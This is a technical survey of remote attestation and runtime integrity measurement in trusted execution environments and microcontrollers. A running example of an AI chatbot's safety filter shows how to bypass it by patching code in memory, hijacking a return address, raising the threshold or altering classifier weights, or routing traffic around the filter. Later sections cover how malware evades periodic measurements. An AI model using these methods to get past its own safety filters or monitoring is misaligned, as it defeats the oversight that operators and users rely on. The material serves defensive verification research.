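# Runtime control-flow attestation and integrity measurement in trusted execution environments

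## What attestation proves, and what a hash taken at load time leaves out

In remote attestation, one computer gives another evidence about the software it is running. The machine that reports on itself is the prover, and the party that checks the report is the verifier. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, describes some typical uses. A bank's server can refuse to deal with a machine in an unknown state, and a hospital can withhold patient records from such a machine. In a machine-learning example, a manufacturer ships a device with an encrypted model on it, and the manufacturer's server releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation.

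The evidence consists mostly of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code or data. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. The verifier compares each measurement with the hash of a copy it already trusts. An ordinary program can't be relied on to measure itself, because malware that had taken over the machine could send the hash of the clean version. So every scheme needs a root of trust, a component that takes or guards the measurements and signs the result. This is usually hardware with a secret key. Nothing on the machine measures the root of trust itself, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

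Cloud computing adds a difficulty because the customer's software runs on somebody else's machine. The provider's hypervisor, the program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one server, can normally read and write all of their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes that access by running code in a hardware-protected area isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A whole virtual machine inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine, and Intel (TDX), AMD (SEV-SNP) and Arm (CCA) each have a design for one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, says that support on graphics processors (GPUs) made TEEs practical for AI. It reports that encrypting the link between processor and GPU adds under 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one, and lists several companies that already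 sell AI inference inside TEEs.

### One exchange, step by step

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, lay out the whole procedure for AMD's version. It starts before the virtual machine (the "guest") runs at all. The hypervisor hands over the guest's initial memory page by page, and the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, folds each page into a running hash:

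$$D_i = \text{SHA-384}(D_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i)$$

Each value $D_i$ is computed from the one before it, so the final digest depends on the pages' contents, their addresses and the order in which they were loaded. In a typical launch, the digest covers the firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, the initial in-memory file system and the processor's starting state.

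Later, the verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The guest copies the nonce into a 64-byte field and requests an attestation report from the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor can't read or alter. The report is about a kilobyte long and contains the launch digest, the firmware versions, some policy flags and those 64 bytes. The Secure Processor signs all of it with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.

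*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces verification to three checks: the signature chains to the chip maker's certificates, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is the one just sent. Asad and colleagues add some that are easy to forget, such as confirming that debug mode is off and that the firmware isn't an old version with known vulnerabilities. The verifier also has to know the correct digest in advance, which requires a build that anyone can reproduce byte for byte, without even a stray timestamp in the binary.

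Besides a nonce, the guest can put a hash of the public key for its encrypted connection in the 64 bytes. A client who checks the report then knows that the connection ends inside the attested guest and not at an impostor in front of it.

A verifier who has done all this properly knows that a genuine AMD chip started a guest from a particular set of bytes. Even that depends on the root of trust being intact. On AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, researchers chained firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the signing keys derive, and could then forge reports. Even if the hardware is sound, the measurement is, in the words of Asad and colleagues, "identity, not behavior". A backdoored image produces a valid digest, and nothing in the digest reveals the backdoor.

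The nonce proves only that the signature is recent, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that a prover may have generated the signed values long before signing them. In SEV-SNP, the launch digest is final before the guest executes its first instruction, so a verifier who requests a new report every minute for three weeks will get the same digest each time, under a fresh signature. The digest does not cover programs that the guest downloads, file systems that it mounts from disk, or changes to its memory while it runs. A deployer can extend the coverage somewhat by having the measured kernel check disk contents against a known hash, and Intel TDX has measurement registers for recording what a virtual machine loads after launch, but both methods still hash things only at the moment they load.

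Load-time hashing is also a poor fit for how people work on AI systems. *INTCC* (2026) points to fine-tuning and exploratory data analysis, where engineers watch intermediate results, adjust settings and sometimes inject debugging code into the running system. The measurement taken at boot is the only basis for trusting the environment, and it does not cover these interventions.

### Four ways past a safety filter

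Suppose a company runs a chatbot and puts a safety filter in front of the model, inside a confidential virtual machine. A classifier gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 for how dangerous it looks. The program compares the score with a threshold, say 0.8, and then either refuses or lets the model answer:

```
1  score = score_prompt(prompt, weights)
2  if score > threshold:
3      return refusal
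4  return model_answer(prompt)
```

A dangerous prompt can still get an answer even if the verifier has checked the report, everything in it matches, and the launch digest covers everything here: the code, the threshold, and the classifier's weights (the learned numbers that determine its scores).

The crudest method, called transient tampering, is to **patch the code in memory and restore it later**. An attacker with write access replaces the comparison on line 2 with instructions that do nothing, sends the prompts, and then puts the original bytes back. The launch digest stays valid throughout because nobody recomputes it. Restoring the bytes matters only if the verifier rehashes the memory from time to time, since a hash taken before the patch and another taken after the repair will both match. Operating systems make patching harder by marking memory as either writable or executable, never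 both. However, *SoK*, a survey of runtime defences by Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, points out that privileged code can typically switch that rule off, so it protects an application much better than it protects the kernel underneath.

An attacker can instead leave the code unchanged and **hijack a return address**. When line 1 calls `score_prompt`, the processor saves the address it must return to on the stack, the region of memory that also holds the function's temporary variables. Suppose the function copies the prompt into a 4,096-byte buffer on the stack without checking the prompt's length. A longer prompt then overwrites the memory beyond the buffer, including the saved return address. This is a buffer overflow, a common hazard in languages like C and C++. If the attacker chooses the extra bytes so that they replace the saved address with the address of line 4, the processor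 jumps there when the function finishes and skips the comparison, even though the code is the same as it was at launch.

Code reuse attacks can do more than skip one comparison. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) showed how to build arbitrary computation out of short instruction sequences already present in a program. *Return-Oriented Programming* (Buchanan, Roemer and Savage, 2008) explains that each sequence ends in a return instruction, so an attacker who controls the stack can fill it with a list of addresses, and each return starts the next sequence. Making memory either writable or executable, but never both, doesn't prevent this, since all the instructions come from memory that is legitimately executable. Jump-oriented programming, another form of code reuse, does the same with jumps and calls in place of returns. Randomizing where things sit in memory makes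 such attacks harder to construct, but the protection is only probabilistic. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) points out that these attacks don't change the hashes used in static attestation, so the protocol succeeds even on a machine that should no longer be trusted.

AI servers have bugs of this sort. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes how an engineer, in their first month at the security firm, found two remotely reachable memory-corruption bugs in NVIDIA's Triton, a program for serving models. The bugs were in the code that handles web requests, including inference requests. That same week, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) published an entry for a Triton flaw in which crafted inputs overflow a stack buffer. Possible results include remote code execution and data tampering. The entry recorded no exploitation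 at the time.

An attacker can also **change only data**, for example by raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.1, which no score will ever exceed, or by altering the weights so that dangerous prompts score 0.1. In both cases the code is intact, the comparison runs, and the program follows the path it normally takes for harmless prompts. Abera and colleagues use a similar example, in which an attacker flips a login variable from false to true so that the program takes its privileged branch. There, a verifier who receives a record of the path can at least tell that the privileged branch ran. The attack on the filter is harder to detect because answering the prompt is the normal outcome, so the verifier would need to know what the score should have been.

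Finally, the operator can **route requests around the filter**. A second copy of the model, with no filter, handles the real traffic, while the attested filter sits idle or handles a few harmless prompts. The attested filter still passes every check because no one has tampered with anything the verifier measures. A client can prevent the simplest version of this by insisting on an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested guest, but this protects only that client, and only if the attested software has no unfiltered entrance of its own. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) states the general limit that attestation certifies which software is on a device but does not guarantee what the device then computes. It describes a remedy called proof of execution, in which the root of trust attests that a particular function ran to completion on a given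 input and produced a given output. Applied to the filter, this would attach evidence to each answer rather than to the machine.

### Checking the path

Control-flow integrity (CFI) and control-flow attestation (CFA) are two families of defence against hijacked execution. Both start from a control-flow graph, a map of a program's blocks of code and the permitted jumps between them. CFI checks jumps on the machine itself and stops the program when it makes a forbidden one. CFA produces signed evidence of the path the program took, for a verifier to judge.

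Ammar and colleagues compare CFI to secure boot, because CFI blocks unauthorized jumps immediately, as secure boot does unauthorized software. They compare CFA to static attestation, because both report to a remote party. A CFA exchange is much like the one above. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) describes a verifier that sends a challenge and a prover that runs its software while a root of trust records a trace of the jumps. Early designs such as C-FLAT returned a single hash of the whole path, and later ones return the full log.

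With the filter, either method should catch the hijacked return, because no legitimate path leads from the end of `score_prompt` straight to line 4. CFI policies often permit more jumps than the program needs, since working out an exact graph for a complex program is an unsolved problem, and attackers have repeatedly exploited those extra jumps. A full CFA log is harder to evade. It can even expose odd paths made entirely of permitted jumps, but only if the verifier can recognize them, and Ammar and colleagues complain that the literature has mostly neglected that task. Neither method does much about the raised threshold, because the log would show the same score, comparison and answer steps as it would for a harmless prompt. If the dangerous prompt never reaches the filter, there is no path to record.

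### Two attackers

The usefulness of a defence depends on who is attacking, and two kinds of attacker recur throughout this field. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, compares them for kernel developers. One is an outsider, who can only send inputs and has to find a bug in the program that receives them. The other is the host, meaning the hypervisor and anyone who operates or has broken into the machine. The paper stresses that the host need not be malicious. Its software is large enough to offer many ways in, which is reason enough not to rely on it.

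The host is far more powerful than the outsider. On an ordinary server, it can pause the guest, take a snapshot, and rewrite line 2 of the filter without exploiting any bug. SEV-SNP is designed to prevent this by encrypting the guest's memory and stopping the host from modifying it without detection. It doesn't stop the outsider, whose overlong prompt arrives as ordinary input and can still exploit a bug in the program inside the TEE. The isolation may even help an intruder who gets in that way, since the host's own monitoring tools can no longer inspect the guest's memory.

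Control-flow attestation can also fail when the host is hostile. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) traces execution on both a processor and its GPU, but trusts the operating system, the GPU drivers and the component that collects the trace. That is reasonable for its main example, a robot that an outsider attacks through its sensors. A hostile host, however, would control those trusted parts and could send the verifier any trace. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) addresses an attacker who runs the operating system and can also exploit a bug inside the TEE.

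Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP's threat model treats the cloud provider as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor, yet assumes that the same provider, as owner of the building, won't attach probes to the memory bus. SEV-SNP was designed to protect a customer from a cloud provider, and it assumes the customer can trust its own software. But if a user or a regulator wants to know whether the safety filter really ran, the party they need to check is the customer, the company that runs the chatbot. That company chose the software inside the TEE and decides which prompts go there.

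## Intel TDX measurement registers: recording what a virtual machine loads

Intel TDX has four extra registers for recording what a guest loads after launch, which AMD's launch digest can't cover. As the guest boots and opens programs, it adds hashes of what it loads to these registers. The signed attestation report includes their values.

The report also contains a fifth hash, MRTD, which does the same job as AMD's launch digest. Intel (2025) describes how it is built in the specification of the TDX module, the Intel software that sits between the hypervisor and the guest. The hash grows page by page, as on AMD, but the module automatically adds only each page's address. A separate command adds the page's contents, 256 bytes at a time. The hypervisor may skip that command for a page that the guest will wipe, but skipping it changes the hash, so a verifier would notice an unexpected omission.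 A final command closes the hash, after which nothing more can be added. MRTD usually covers just the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the guest and finds its operating system.

The four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, hold 48 bytes each and start at zero. Software in the guest can read them but change them only by extending them. To extend a register, the TDX module appends the new data to the old value, hashes the result, and stores that hash as the new value.

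$$\text{RTMR}_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA-384}(\text{RTMR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{data})$$

Intel took the rule from the configuration registers of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs. Linux has made the TDX registers available as files since version 6.16. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2025), reading one of these files returns the register's current value, and writing 48 bytes to it extends the register. The file for MRTD is read-only. The pull request that added the files, archived by Openwall (2025), describes a general scheme for publishing TEE measurements, first used for TDX.

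### Replaying the log

Suppose a guest records two events in one register. It loads an operating-system kernel with hash $k$, and then the safety filter with hash $f$. The register goes through three values:

$$R_0 = 000\ldots0$$
$$R_1 = \text{SHA-384}(R_0 \,\|\, k)$$
$$R_2 = \text{SHA-384}(R_1 \,\|\, f)$$

At the end, the register holds only $R_2$, and nobody can work out $k$ or $f$ from that value. So the guest also keeps an event log, a list of what it recorded, in order, and sends it with the report. The verifier replays the log by starting from 48 zero bytes and applying the rule to each entry in turn. If the result equals the $R_2$ in the report, the log matches what the guest recorded. The verifier still has to check whether $k$ and $f$ are the hashes of software it trusts.

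Suppose the operator had instead loaded a filter without the comparison, whose hash is $b$. The register then holds $\text{SHA-384}(R_1 \,\|\, b)$. The operator can edit the log freely, but deleting the entry makes the replay end at $R_1$, and replacing $b$ with $f$ makes it end at $R_2$, neither of which matches the report. Extending the register again doesn't help, because finding data that brings it to $R_2$ would take around $2^{384}$ guesses. The register returns to zero only when the hypervisor builds a new virtual machine, and that machine has to record its whole boot again.

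All this depends on recording each program before running it, so that a malicious program's hash is already in the register by the time it has control. But if malicious code is in control when the next program loads, it can record the clean hash $f$ and run a different program. A verifier therefore has to read the log from the first entry, since each entry is only as reliable as the software recorded before it.

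The log needs no protection of its own because the signed report covers the registers. TDX produces the signature in two steps. The processor first authenticates the report with a secret key, in a way that only software on the same machine can check. A small program called a quoting enclave then checks the report and signs it so that outsiders can verify it. The verifier has to trust the processor, the quoting enclave and the TDX module.

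### From firmware to files

The guest's software determines what goes into each register, and conventions differ. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives a mapping in which RTMR0 holds the firmware's settings, RTMR1 holds the kernel, the initial in-memory file system and the boot parameters, RTMR2 is for applications, and RTMR3 is free. *A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt and colleagues, 2025) puts the boot parameters in RTMR2 and leaves RTMR3 for events after boot. A verifier needs to know which convention the guest follows to interpret the values.

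Intel's *Trust Domain Integrity Overview* (2025) describes how Intel's verification service checks a guest on Google Cloud. The service replays the guest's boot log against the RTMRs, then compares MRTD and the kernel's hash with values that the customer supplies. Google publishes reference values for its firmware, but cloud providers don't publish any for kernels, so customers have to collect those from a machine they already trust. Customers can also omit the kernel hash and require only that secure boot was on, which confirms that the kernel had a valid signature but doesn't identify the kernel.

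On Azure, the boot record goes through a virtual TPM, which is part of a software layer beneath the guest's operating system, and the service checks that the TDX report covers that TPM's key. The virtual TPM therefore has to be trusted too. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the major clouds and concluded that all of them keep control of critical parts of the software that confidential virtual machines rely on.

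A kernel is easy to record because it's a single file that loads once. Disks are harder because hashing a whole disk at boot can take a long time. Linux has a tool for this called dm-verity, and *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024) describes how it works. Whoever prepares the disk builds a Merkle tree by dividing the disk into blocks, hashing each block, and then repeatedly hashing the hashes in groups until one root hash remains.

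For example, 8 GiB of model weights fills 2,097,152 blocks of 4,096 bytes. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in a block. The first layer of hashes takes up 16,384 blocks, the next takes up 128, and the last is a single block, whose hash is the root. When the guest reads a block of weights, the kernel needs to check only that block and the three blocks of hashes above it. If any hash doesn't match, the kernel halts the machine.

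The root hash then has to be included in the boot record. Wilke and Scopelliti put it on the kernel's command line. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, build it into the same file as the kernel, and the firmware measures that file into RTMR1. Either way, the hash covers every byte on the disk. The disk has to be read-only, so Wilke and Scopelliti keep directories that need writing, such as `/tmp`, in memory, where dm-verity doesn't apply. Because dm-verity checks data only as it is read from the disk, it also doesn't check the weights once they are in memory.

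Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures individual files. Reiner Sailer and three colleagues introduced it in a 2004 paper, and Linux adopted it in version 2.6.30. Before a program opens a file or maps it into memory, IMA can hash the file, add an entry to a list, and extend a register. In its optional appraisal mode, it also compares the hash with a stored one and refuses access if they differ.

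IMA is designed to use a TPM, which a TDX guest doesn't have by default. Intel's *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain* describes a modified kernel in which IMA extends an RTMR, but warns that the code may never become part of official Linux. The alternative is a virtual TPM, which lets IMA run unmodified.

IMA's policy determines which files it records. One of the built-in policies that Intel lists covers every program that anyone runs, every file that a program maps for execution, and every file that the root user reads. Suppose the safety filter is a Python module in a server that runs under an ordinary account. This policy would record the Python interpreter, but not the module, the settings file that contains its threshold, or the classifier's weights, because Python reads them as ordinary files without root privileges. The deployer has to write extra rules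 for these files or put them on a disk that dm-verity protects.

A log that only grows is also awkward on a busy server. Yang and colleagues work with Kubernetes, which constantly starts and stops small groups of containers called pods. If each pod extended a register, a verifier would need the full history, including pods that ended long ago, to check one that is still running. Their system records the platform in RTMR3 and stops extending that register after setup. When a pod requests a report, a program called the agent puts a hash of the pod's identity and specification in the report's 64-byte free field. The verifier relies on the agent to fill in that field correctly, so the system also records the agent's configuration and public key in RTMR3.

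### The same registers on AMD and Arm

SEV-SNP's launch digest normally covers only the firmware, according to Wilke and Scopelliti and to Eisoldt and colleagues. A method called measured direct boot extends it to the kernel, the initial file system and the command line. Before launch, the hypervisor hashes these three components and writes the hashes into a table inside the firmware image, so they become part of the digest. When the guest starts, the firmware hashes the components itself and refuses to boot if they don't match the table. An untrusted hypervisor therefore can't swap the kernel undetected. If it writes the expected hashes but loads a different kernel, the firmware refuses to boot, and if it writes different hashes, the digest changes. In 2024, however, Wilke and Scopelliti couldn't fully use this method on the big public clouds, which didn't let customers bring their own firmware.

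Rezabek and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP has no equivalent of the RTMRs. The launch digest is still the only measurement of the guest's software in version 5 of AMD's report, which Asad and colleagues describe in June 2026. Two new fields show which vulnerability fixes were active at launch and which are active now, but they cover the platform underneath the guest. A customer who wants a running record of what the guest loads on AMD has to add a virtual TPM.

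Arm's CCA has both kinds of register. The Realm Initial Measurement (RIM) corresponds to MRTD, and the Realm Extensible Measurements (REMs) can only be extended, like the RTMRs. However, Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commodity CCA hardware in 2025, and Mordaunt reported in *Confidential Computing on Arm* in July 2026 that developers were still adding support for CCA hosts to Linux.

The table follows Rezabek and colleagues' mapping, with direct boot added.

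| What the guest loads | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | Launch digest | RIM |
| Firmware settings | RTMR0 | None | REM0 |
| Kernel, initial file system, boot parameters | RTMR1 | Launch digest, with measured direct boot only | REM1 |
| Applications | RTMR2 | None | REM2 |
| Free for other uses | RTMR3 | None | REM3 |

### What "runtime" means here

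The "runtime" in "runtime measurement register" means that the guest can add loading events after launch. Nothing inspects the software again while it runs. Suppose the guest loads the filter at 9:00, and IMA hashes the file and extends a register. At 9:05 an attacker overwrites the comparison on line 2 in memory. At 9:10 the verifier requests a report, replays the log, and finds every entry correct. IMA had no new event to record because the file on disk hadn't changed and the guest hadn't loaded anything new.

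The same is true of a hijacked return address, or of a threshold or weights that an attacker changes in memory. Catching the patch requires measuring the memory again, as ERASMUS, RATA and *PDRIMA* (2025) do.

The registers make some attacks harder. With a suitable IMA policy, loading a kernel module or running a downloaded tool to patch memory leaves an entry in the log. So does an operator's starting a second model server without a filter in the same virtual machine, if the log doesn't already contain that program. But an attacker who exploits a bug in a running program, like the bugs in Triton, doesn't have to load anything, and the operator can run the second server on another machine. The registers are also useless if the report comes from a machine that wasn't protected, as in the TEE.fail and Fabricked attacks.

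### PS-UIE: checking programs from a more privileged layer

IMA is part of the guest's kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel also controls the measurement process. They can't remove old entries from the register, but they can stop adding new ones or add false ones. In *PS-UIE*, Mao and Chang (2026) try to fix this by moving the measurement process somewhere the kernel can't reach.

One system uses a feature of SEV-SNP that divides a guest into four privilege levels. Linux runs at the second level, and a monitor runs at the top one, in memory that Linux can't alter. Hooks in the Linux kernel call the monitor when a new program starts, when a program maps a file such as a shared library as executable, and when a program makes existing memory executable. The monitor reads the code from the guest's memory, hashes it, and looks the hash up in a signed policy. Linux is supposed to grant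 permission only if the monitor allows it.

Injected code often sits in memory that isn't backed by a file, so PS-UIE prevents programs from making such memory executable. This can also block just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code as a program runs.

The monitor logs each decision and extends the entry's hash into a register of a virtual TPM, which runs at the same top level. This gives an AMD guest a running record that its hardware doesn't provide, and a verifier replays the log as on TDX. At first the monitor only records what the guest loads. A trusted third party checks that record and then issues a signed policy tied to the register's value at that point. Later policies carry a counter, so nobody can reinstall an old one.

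Mao and Chang measured the slowdown from PS-UIE on an AMD EPYC server. Starting a 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long as without it, and starting a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long, because the monitor hashes all the executable code before the program starts. Loading one shared library took between 1.71 and 3.29 times as long, and loading sixteen took about 2.6 times as long.

A faster mode cuts the figure for sixteen libraries to about 1.3. It lets the Linux kernel reject files without calling the monitor when they are definitely not on the approved list, so it speeds up only rejections. An approved library still has to go through the full check. A model server that runs for weeks incurs most of this overhead once, at startup. But the largest file in the tests was 1 MB, and machine-learning libraries can be hundreds of megabytes.

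Mao and Chang report no attack experiments. They argue from the design that their system is secure, and the argument assumes that the hooks in the Linux kernel pass every request to the monitor. This is a big assumption, since the point of moving the monitor was to avoid relying on that kernel. An attacker who controls the kernel can't forge the monitor's approval or rewrite its log, but can make memory executable without sending the monitor a request, leaving no entry in the log. VMPL-KMI, an earlier system that Mao and Chang describe, gives stronger protection to kernel modules, the pieces of code that Linux adds to its kernel while running. It uses the hardware's page permissions to protect a module's code after the module loads.

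If the safety filter were a compiled program, PS-UIE would stop an unapproved version from starting. It should also catch some patches. If a process makes its code writable and non-executable, changes line 2 and then requests execute permission again, that request triggers a new measurement. An attacker who writes the patch from inside the kernel needs no new permission, so the monitor isn't notified. PS-UIE also doesn't check Python modules, thresholds or weights, because Linux treats them as data.

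## ERASMUS, RATA and PDRIMA: measuring again to catch tampering that erases itself

Transient tampering, such as patching line 2 of the safety filter and restoring it before the next hash, exploits the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. The verifier checks the code and relies on it later, with no evidence of what happened in between.

Most of the work on this problem concerns microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors, meters and appliances. They typically run at 1 to 16 MHz and have about 64 KB of memory. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) gives the example of sensors that measure a city's energy use. The verifier attests these sensors once per billing cycle, so an attacker can install a program that reports false readings, then put the original back just before the check. Keeping the date secret doesn't help, because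 the malware can watch the connection for the verifier's request and erase itself when the request arrives, so that the device hashes clean memory.

### ERASMUS: measuring on a timer

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, removed this warning by making the device measure itself on a timer. At each scheduled time $t$, protected code on the device hashes the memory and produces a record:

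$$M_t = \langle t,\ H(\text{mem}_t),\ \text{MAC}_K(t, H(\text{mem}_t)) \rangle$$

$H$ is an ordinary hash. The last part is a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the secret key $K$. Only the measurement code can read $K$ on the device, and the verifier has a copy.

The device keeps its records in ordinary, unprotected memory, and the verifier collects them later. Malware can delete or alter a record, but it can't forge one without $K$, and a missing or invalid record is a sign of tampering. The device stores the records in a fixed number of slots, which it reuses in rotation. With 144 slots and a measurement every 10 minutes, the verifier has to collect at least once a day. It learns of an infection only when it collects, possibly a day later.

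Collection takes almost no time. On a 1 GHz development board, Carpent and colleagues needed 285.6 milliseconds to hash 10 MB of memory, but only 0.015 milliseconds to send the stored records.

The scheme depends on a clock that software can't change. Suppose malware is active when the 9:10 measurement runs. If it could change the clock, it could delete that measurement, set the time back to 9:05 and erase itself. Five minutes later the device would measure its clean memory and stamp the result 9:10. The malware could then reinfect the device and set the clock forward, and the verifier would find a complete set of clean records. For the microcontroller version, Carpent and colleagues built the clock as a 64-bit counter and removed the wire that would let software write to it.

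### The odds of catching a short attack

Suppose the device measures itself every $T$ seconds, and an attacker who can't predict the times tampers with it for $d$ seconds, where $d$ is less than $T$. The next measurement is equally likely to come at any moment in the next $T$ seconds. It catches the tampering if it comes within the first $d$ of them, so

$$P(\text{detection}) \approx \frac{d}{T}$$

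If the attacker patches the filter for $d = 30$ seconds and measurements happen every $T = 10$ minutes, the chance of detection is 30/600, or 5%. An attacker who does this $n$ times, independently, gets caught at least once with probability $1-(1-d/T)^n$, which is 51% after 14 attacks and 90% after 45. Splitting one 30-second attack into thirty independent one-second attacks doesn't help the attacker, since each has a 1 in 600 chance of detection and the total is still about 5%.

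Measuring more often improves the odds of catching tampering but uses more processor time. If one measurement takes $c$ seconds and the device measures every $T$ seconds, it spends a fraction $c/T$ of its time on measurement. Carpent and colleagues report that measuring 10 KB takes about 7 seconds on an 8 MHz chip. The table combines their timings with the 30-second attack.

| Time between measurements | Chance of detection | Processor time, 10 KB at 8 MHz | Processor time, 10 MB at 1 GHz |
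|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 23% | 1% |

Catching shorter attacks with certainty would take too much of the processor's time. The 8 MHz chip can't reliably catch a one-second attack because a single measurement takes seven seconds. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon make the same point with a much faster hash, which covers 4 KB in 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second. They assume that the malware needs a million cycles to get in, do its work and erase itself. To be sure of catching it, the gap between measurements must be shorter than a million cycles, so the device's application gets less than 1/(1 + 3.6), or 21.74%, of the processor. They add that some attacks, such as changing one output signal to trigger a motor, probably need far fewer than a million cycles.

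All of this assumes that the attacker can't predict when measurements will happen. If they happen every 10 minutes, anyone who learns the time of one knows the rest, and can tamper for nine and a half minutes out of every ten without being detected. In ERASMUS, an attacker can easily learn the time because the measurement records are timestamped and stored in unprotected memory.

Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals. The device picks each one with a random-number generator seeded with $K$, and hides the timer from other software. If the interval varies between 5 and 15 minutes, an attacker who has just seen a measurement has five safe minutes. If it ranges from 0 to 20 minutes, there is no safe period, but a 30-second attack right after a measurement has only a 30/1,200, or 2.5%, chance of detection, half of what the formula gives for the same average interval.

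Measurement intervals vary widely in practice. *ESAU* (2026), a proposal for attesting large networks of devices, notes that the attestation framework Keylime repeats its check every 2 seconds by default. *ESAU* itself uses 30 minutes to an hour, because 2 seconds is too short for a large network with communication delays. At *ESAU*'s intervals, the chance of catching a 30-second attack is between 0.8% and 1.7%. Checking every 2 seconds doesn't help Keylime catch a patch in memory, because Keylime reads a TPM's registers, which such a patch doesn't change.

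### Code that moves during a measurement

Malware can also try to evade a measurement already under way. Suppose the device hashes ten blocks of memory in order, and the malware is in block 8. If it can interrupt the hashing after block 3, it can copy itself into block 3 and restore the original contents of block 8. The final hash is then correct, even though the malware is still in memory.

The usual solution is to disable interrupts until the hash is complete, so that nothing else can run. This also stops the device's real work, for seven seconds in the example above. Letting urgent tasks cancel a measurement isn't much better, since malware could cancel every measurement. *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) discusses two alternatives, which are locking the memory and hashing its blocks in a shuffled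 order. The cheapest chips have no hardware for locking memory.

A design called SMARM does the shuffling. It hashes the blocks in a secret random order and allows interrupts only between blocks. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon (2026), in *SMARM+*, explain that the malware's best strategy is to jump to another block after each step. With $n$ blocks, it has a $1/n$ chance of being in the next block each time, so it escapes the whole measurement with probability

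$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

Seven full passes bring this below 0.1%, but take seven times as long as one. The device also has to store the secret order where malware can't read it. For 256 KB divided into 64-byte blocks, the order of the 4,096 blocks takes up 6 KB of protected memory. Larger blocks need less storage, but measuring each one keeps interrupts disabled for longer, which Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon found badly disrupted real-time tasks. One of their variants avoids storing the order by calculating each position from a key, though this makes the measurement slower.

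Shuffling does nothing about malware that leaves before the measurement starts.

### RATA: recording the last write

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's RATA takes a different approach to malware that erases itself before it can be measured. A small piece of hardware records the time of the last write to program memory, where the device keeps its code. The attestation report covers that record as well as the code. Malware has to write to program memory to erase itself, so the erasure changes the recorded time.

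RATA's hardware has to detect writes to program memory from both the processor and direct memory access (DMA), which lets other components write to memory without going through the processor. When either one writes to program memory, RATA stores the current time in a field called the Latest Modification Time (LMT). Software can read this field, but any attempt to write to it resets the chip.

Suppose a verifier installs new firmware on Monday at 9:00. On Tuesday at 14:00 an attacker patches it, and 30 seconds later restores the original. On Thursday the verifier sends a challenge, and the device returns the LMT along with a MAC over the challenge and the whole of program memory, including the LMT. The code is correct, but the LMT is Tuesday at 14:00:30, and the verifier knows it didn't authorize a change then. If the device sends a false LMT, the MAC won't match.

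An attacker who reprograms the chip through a cable has to restart it, and RATA updates the LMT at every restart. The verifier therefore can't distinguish an ordinary power cut from a modification, and can't rule out tampering before the power cut.

This version, RATA-A, needs a secure clock synchronized with the verifier's. Such clocks are rare on cheap chips, and *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024) describes RATA-A as useful only for demonstrating the idea.

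RATA-B uses the verifier's challenges in place of a clock. Suppose the LMT field contains challenge 41, and the verifier recorded when it received a valid response to that challenge. If nothing writes to program memory before challenge 42 arrives, the field stays at 41. Otherwise, the hardware replaces 41 with 42 before computing the response. The verifier can then infer that the code changed at some point after the response to challenge 41 arrived.

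RATA-B works only if the device authenticates each request and the verifier never reuses a challenge. Otherwise, an attacker could tamper with the code and then resend challenge 41 to the device, which would put the old value back in the field.

### What the proof covers

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon define security as a game between a verifier and an attacker. The verifier picks a starting time $t_0$. The attacker controls all the ordinary software on the device and can run the attestation code at will. At a later time $t_{att}$, the attacker receives a new challenge. The attacker wins by producing a response that the verifier accepts as proof of the expected code $M$, when program memory actually held something else in the meantime:

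$$\exists\, t_i,\ t_0 \le t_i \le t_{att}: \text{memory}(t_i) \ne M$$

A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of winning. ERASMUS does not meet this definition because an attacker can win by tampering between two measurements.

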